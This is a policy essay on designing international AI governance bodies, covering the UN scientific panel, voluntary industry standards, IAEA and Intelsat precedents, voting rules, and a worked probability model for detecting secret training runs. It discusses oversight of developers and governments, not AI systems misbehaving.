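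They found it harder to agree on the role of governments. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for guiding the panel, and rich countries opposed any channel. Under a May 2025 draft, a committee would have chosen the experts. States would have nominated and elected ten of its members, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In the final version, the Secretary-General recommends all 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, which also quotes an American representative's complaint about "the nontransparent way" the experts were chosen. The panel is funded from "existing resources" and from voluntary gifts that donors must make public. The resolution does not specify how the experts should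 reach decisions, and they chose to include only findings with broad scientific support, as their co-chair Maria Ressa explains in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that the leading developers begin a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support". It also promised to argue for compatible international standards on measuring what models can do and on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. A voluntary scheme can begin without inspectors, government votes or a public budget. But its members would be writing standards for themselves, and nobody could compel a company that decided to leave. If the scheme failed, neither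 a secretariat nor member governments would obviously be to blame.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international "governance mechanism over the labs", citing aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Inspection is one job it could do, but of these models only the IAEA's would let inspectors enter a data centre against its owner's wishes. IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites, a board of governments can demand further access, and members must pay contributions. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how states apply its safety rules, but a state can depart from a rule by giving notice. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, decides by consensus, and its standards have no legal force. Many of its staff are on loan from its member central banks and regulators.

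*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, treats Intelsat as a precedent for developing AGI jointly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. States founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. Members put up the capital and had votes in proportion to their shares. Comsat, an American company, represented the United States and held about 61 per cent of the votes at first. It also managed the system, so the largest shareholder in effect supplied the staff. If an AI project copied this arrangement and went wrong, it would be difficult to tell whether the secretariat or the American government was to blame.

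### Two diagnoses and their remedies

A designer who fears a rigid or complacent staff will want outsiders to check its work and disrupt its routines, while one who fears member states will want to keep governments from controlling the staff.

| Remedy | Danger | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Culture | Independent specialists re-examine a sample of cases, including places the staff never thought to look |
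| Mixed recruitment | Culture | No single profession, country or company supplies most of the staff |
| Dissent channel | Culture | An inspector can take a disagreement to the governing board without a supervisor's permission |
| Expiry dates | Culture | A rule lapses after a few years unless somebody shows that it still works |
| Secured funding | Governments | Members commit money years ahead and cannot withdraw it over an unwelcome finding |
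| Access rights | Governments | The treaty lets inspectors in at short notice, so they need not bargain over each visit |
| Automatic trigger | Governments | A specified finding starts an inspection, or goes to every member, without a vote |
| Limits on vetoes | Governments | Only a large group of members can stop an inspection |

Expiry dates conflict with secured funding, a problem the UN panel may soon face. The experts' first full report is due in 2027, and the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel during its 82nd session, which opens that September. The experts serve in a personal capacity and nobody can give them orders. But any of them who want the panel to survive will know, while writing, which governments are about to decide its future. It would be safer to put the expiry date on particular rules and let the body continue.

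Automatic triggers allow inspections to go ahead even when governments are timid, but they may encourage rule-following for its own sake. A treaty might require an inspection whenever a company trains a model with more than a certain amount of computation. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less, inspectors could keep visiting large, harmless projects while missing small, dangerous ones. The IAEA fell into a similar habit when it scheduled visits by the amount of material in each reactor. Letting staff waive the trigger would solve that problem, but powerful governments would press them to waive it. It seems better to let staff add inspections below the threshold but not cancel any above it.

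Mixed recruitment is difficult because few people understand the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. Four of the UN panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If an inspectorate hired heavily from those firms, its inspectors might share the firms' view of acceptable risk, but if it hired only from elsewhere, they might not know what to look for. It could borrow specialists from governments instead, but officials who expect to return to a ministry have a reason to protect their standing there. The least bad answer is probably to use all three sources and to pair inspectors from different ones on each visit.

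Outside auditors can also serve the interests of whoever chooses them. If governments choose them, a government that dislikes a finding can send in auditors who will attack it, and if the director chooses them, they may be too lenient. Appointing auditors for fixed terms, with neither the director nor any one government able to remove them, would reduce both risks but not eliminate them.

Lall found that organizations tend to perform better when their staff are more independent of governments, which supports the second group of remedies. But none of the organizations he studied controlled anything that could do as much damage as a highly capable AI system.

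### When the staff control the AI

When inspectors make a mistake, they usually miss something that another government or a journalist may still find. The staff of a joint development project would have the dangerous system in their own building, and the measures that shield them from governments would also protect their mistakes from scrutiny.

The project's engineers might skip part of a safety test to meet a deadline. If nothing went wrong, they might skip it again on the next model, and after two years newcomers would think the shortened version was the full test. Barnett and Finnemore would call this normalized deviance. If the treaty guaranteed the project's money and barred governments from interfering in technical decisions, only the project's own staff would be in a position to notice the problem, and they would already be used to it. Ressa told reporters that no expert can promise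 that the most advanced systems will follow instructions, so one careless test could matter a great deal.

Governments might also be unable to take back the powers they delegated. They normally control an organization by withholding money or replacing its leaders. A body with a very capable AI could perhaps sell the AI's services, use it for work that would otherwise need more staff, and understand its own activities far better than any minister could. Lall counted earned income as part of a staff's freedom from governments. That freedom may protect good work in an aid agency, but it would weaken the last check on an AI body that was doing its job badly.

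The two jobs therefore call for opposite voting rules. For an inspectorate, doing nothing is usually more dangerous, so an inspection should go ahead unless many governments object. For a developer, carrying on may be more dangerous, so work should stop unless many governments agree to continue. In a body with 20 members, for example, it might take 14 votes to cancel an inspection and 14 to begin training a more powerful model, so any seven members could prevent the training.

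Seven governments might also abuse the power to halt the project, either to win concessions on something else or because a rival of the project had asked them to. This would take more effort if a halt lapsed after a month unless its supporters renewed it, although a month may be too short to find a subtle fault.

Protection from governments would also matter in a joint project, because a majority could use the system against everyone else. Altman told the Security Council in September that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. A project in which one government began with 61 per cent of the votes would give the others little assurance of that, because that government would hold a majority by itself.

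### A suspected secret training run

An invented example can show which remedy helps most. Suppose a treaty obliges countries to declare every AI training run above a certain size, and one country secretly starts such a run in a large data centre. For there to be a response, the inspectorate has to detect the run, its staff have to report it to the member governments, and the governments have to act. If the chances of these steps are *d*, *r* and *a*, each given that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of a response is *d* × *r* × *a*.

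| | Detection | Reporting | Action | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reform | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Staff report more | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Governments act more | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Both reforms | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

If the staff reported every run they detected, the chance would rise only to 0.27, whereas if governments always acted, it would rise to 0.63. Government action makes the bigger difference with these numbers because it is the least reliable step and so has the most room for improvement. This does not mean that governments are usually the problem. If the chances of reporting and action were reversed, to 0.3 and 0.7, reforming the staff would help more.

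The table also assumes that one step can change while the others stay the same, which is unlikely if staff decide what to report by guessing what governments will do. Suppose half of all secret runs take place in countries with powerful friends. Governments would act on only 5 per cent of reports about those countries, so the staff report only 45 per cent of the runs they detect there. Elsewhere, governments would act on 55 per cent of reports, and the staff report 95 per cent of the runs they detect. The average chances of reporting and action are still 0.7 and 0.3, but the overall chance of a response is now about 0.25, because the staff report most often where governments are most likely to act. The chance of a response is 2 per cent for a secret run in a country with powerful friends and 47 per cent for one elsewhere.

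If a new rule makes staff everywhere report 95 per cent of the runs they detect, the overall chance rises from 0.25 to 0.26. The same improvement in reporting added almost seven percentage points in the table, but it adds only about one here because the extra reports go to governments that will do nothing with them.

A change in how governments respond would now achieve much more. If they became willing to act on 60 per cent of reports, whichever country was involved, the staff would have no reason to hold back. Reporting would rise to 95 per cent by itself, and the chance of a response would rise to 51 per cent. If the staff had been silent out of habit, reporting would stay at 70 per cent and the chance of a response would reach only 38 per cent. So a designer who doesn't know why the staff are silent can't predict what a reform will achieve, although its result would give some evidence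 of the reason.

More reporting can even do harm. Suppose the inspectorate looks into 100 odd patterns of electricity use a year, and five of them are secret training runs. Its staff correctly flag 90 per cent of the secret runs but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless cases. In an average year they raise 4.5 real alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of the flags are correct. Governments may be reasonable to hesitate over such reports. If the staff started to pass on every flag, including those they privately doubted, governments might pay less attention to all of them. With the chance of reporting at 0.95, the overall chance of a response falls below its original level once the chance that governments act on a report drops below 0.22.

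The chance of a response also affects whether a government cheats at all. Suppose it gains *G* from a secret run if nobody responds and loses *L* if somebody does. If the chance of a response is *p*, cheating benefits the government on average when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. When *p* is 0.19, the loss has to be more than four times the gain to deter cheating. When *p* is 0.51, a loss slightly smaller than the gain is enough. The country with powerful friends faces only a 2 per cent chance of a response, so the loss would have to be nearly 50 times the gain, and governments seem unlikely to impose a penalty that large on a friend.

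None of these calculations includes time. A training run may last only a few months, and a government that refuses to admit inspectors could keep arguing until it is over. Other governments might well act eventually, but only after the model was finished and copied elsewhere. An automatic trigger is most useful here, because inspectors could be sent within days and governments could argue about penalties later.

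### Leaving a record of who decided what

If an international AI body failed to respond well to a problem, people would want to know whether its staff had kept quiet or its member governments had refused to act. Its founding treaty could make this easier to find out by requiring the body to publish its recommendations, record its votes and keep a log of its decisions.

If the body had to publish its staff's recommendations, the staff would have to say what a job requires before they find out what governments will accept. In 1993, UN officials lowered their estimate of the troops needed in Rwanda before the Security Council saw it, so no government had to refuse the larger number. However, publishing a recommendation to inspect a particular data centre would warn its owner, who could delete files or move equipment within hours, and might reveal how the inspectorate had detected the training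 run. Delaying publication until the inspection is over, or for a fixed period such as 90 days, would avoid most of these problems.

Some details should stay secret for longer. According to AISI's summary, an essay by Canada's safety institute favours as much openness as possible about why and how evaluators test a model, but with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators would withhold dangerous material such as data on biological weapons and methods for defeating a model's safeguards. An inspectorate could do the same, provided that somebody independent checked what it withheld, because it could otherwise hide embarrassing information by calling it dangerous.

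Publication also lets the staff protect themselves. Officials who know that governments will refuse an intrusive inspection lose nothing by recommending it, and can point to the recommendation if disaster follows. An investigator who had only the published papers would then blame the governments, even if the officials had privately told those governments that there was no hurry.

Recorded votes would make it harder for governments to hide their part in a collective decision. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on the AI panel without a vote. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text. If that vagueness later causes problems, the formal record will not show which governments preferred it. But a vote alone may not reveal what a government wanted. All 15 members of the Security Council voted to cut the force in Rwanda,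 including Nigeria, which had argued for strengthening it. Governments should therefore also have to state in writing which options they were willing to support.

Governments may find it harder to change their minds once they have taken a public position. Madeleine Albright might not have persuaded Washington to soften its instructions on Rwanda if the United States had already published its reasons for wanting all UN peacekeepers withdrawn. An AI body could keep discussions private and record only the final positions, but the record would then omit much of the pressure that shaped them.

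A decision log would be the most useful of the three for judging whether bureaucratic culture or member states were to blame for a failure. Staff would record each option they considered, who dropped it and why. They could also note whether they dropped it because they expected a refusal, and from whom. An investigator could then distinguish options dropped for that reason from options nobody had thought of.

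An international AI body could keep a log of its officials' doubts, but people who expect strangers to read their notes write fewer of them and use the telephone instead. A log that omits those calls may mislead readers more than having no log, because it looks complete. Sealing the log for ten years, except to an official inquiry, would encourage candour, as would a rule against disciplining officials for doubts they recorded in good faith. Neither the body's head nor its members should keep the only copy, given that the UN blacked out parts of the Petrie report on its own conduct in Sri Lanka. An outside archive could receive a sealed copy every day, so that nobody could rewrite an entry after a disaster.

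Warnings need the same treatment. Ressa said of the panel's preliminary report that the world "can no longer say we did not know". That is fair about the general risks, but a general warning to 193 countries does not show that any particular government ignored a danger it could have prevented. To show that, an investigator needs to know which ministry received which warning, and on what day. The panel's cautious consensus rule may also keep an accurate warning out of the report if only a few members believe it. The panel could easily publish dissenting opinions with the dissenters' names.

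### Would great powers join a body they could not block?

The most practical objection to all this is that powerful governments will stay out of any body they cannot control. Critics can point to several statements by the American government. The representative who complained about the selection of the UN panel also said "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. At a meeting in September, Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to companies and his French counterpart called for an international framework, but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). On 19 November Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according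 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

An inspectorate without the United States would miss most of the computing power it was meant to inspect. The UN panel reported that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. If both stayed out, the inspectorate would cover only the remaining 10 per cent. If both joined with full vetoes, it would cover nearly all of that computing power, but either country could block action against itself.

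Altman answers that rivals have governed dangerous technologies together before. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA, and neither had a veto on its Board. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so the two great powers were mostly agreeing to have other countries inspected. With AI, the countries furthest ahead would have to open their own data centres to inspectors, which makes the IAEA a much less encouraging precedent.

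Governments may accept limits on some vetoes if they keep others. A treaty could let any great power block sanctions against itself but not an inspection or the publication of the findings. Each power would risk an embarrassing report, but so would its rivals. Since 1995, a ruling in a trade dispute at the World Trade Organization has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. The United States accepted that rule when it joined, but years later it refused to approve new appeal judges, and by December 2019 there were too few left to hear a new case. A treaty that limits vetoes over decisions therefore needs to limit them over appointments and budgets as well.

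Great powers might also accept a veto that weakens over time. The United States could block decisions in Intelsat's early years, but a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share of the votes at 40 per cent. By then the network existed and membership was worth having. An AI body might also begin with a strong American position that declined on a fixed schedule. The danger is that AI may develop so quickly that the most important decisions come while the veto is still at full strength.

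Other governments could also start without the reluctant ones, as China did with WAICO. The resulting body would be worthwhile for training specialists and agreeing on how to test models, and a later American government might join if it already worked. But it would be nearly useless for discovering secret training runs in the United States or China.

Finally, rivals can agree on small things without creating a body. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and an international system for reporting serious incidents, among other measures. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing covers modest versions of both. The dialogue holds no votes, so neither government can be outvoted, and either can leave whenever it likes. But it also has no staff who could contradict the two governments. If one of them failed to report an incident,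 the other would have only its own intelligence to rely on, and everybody else would have to choose between two official accounts.
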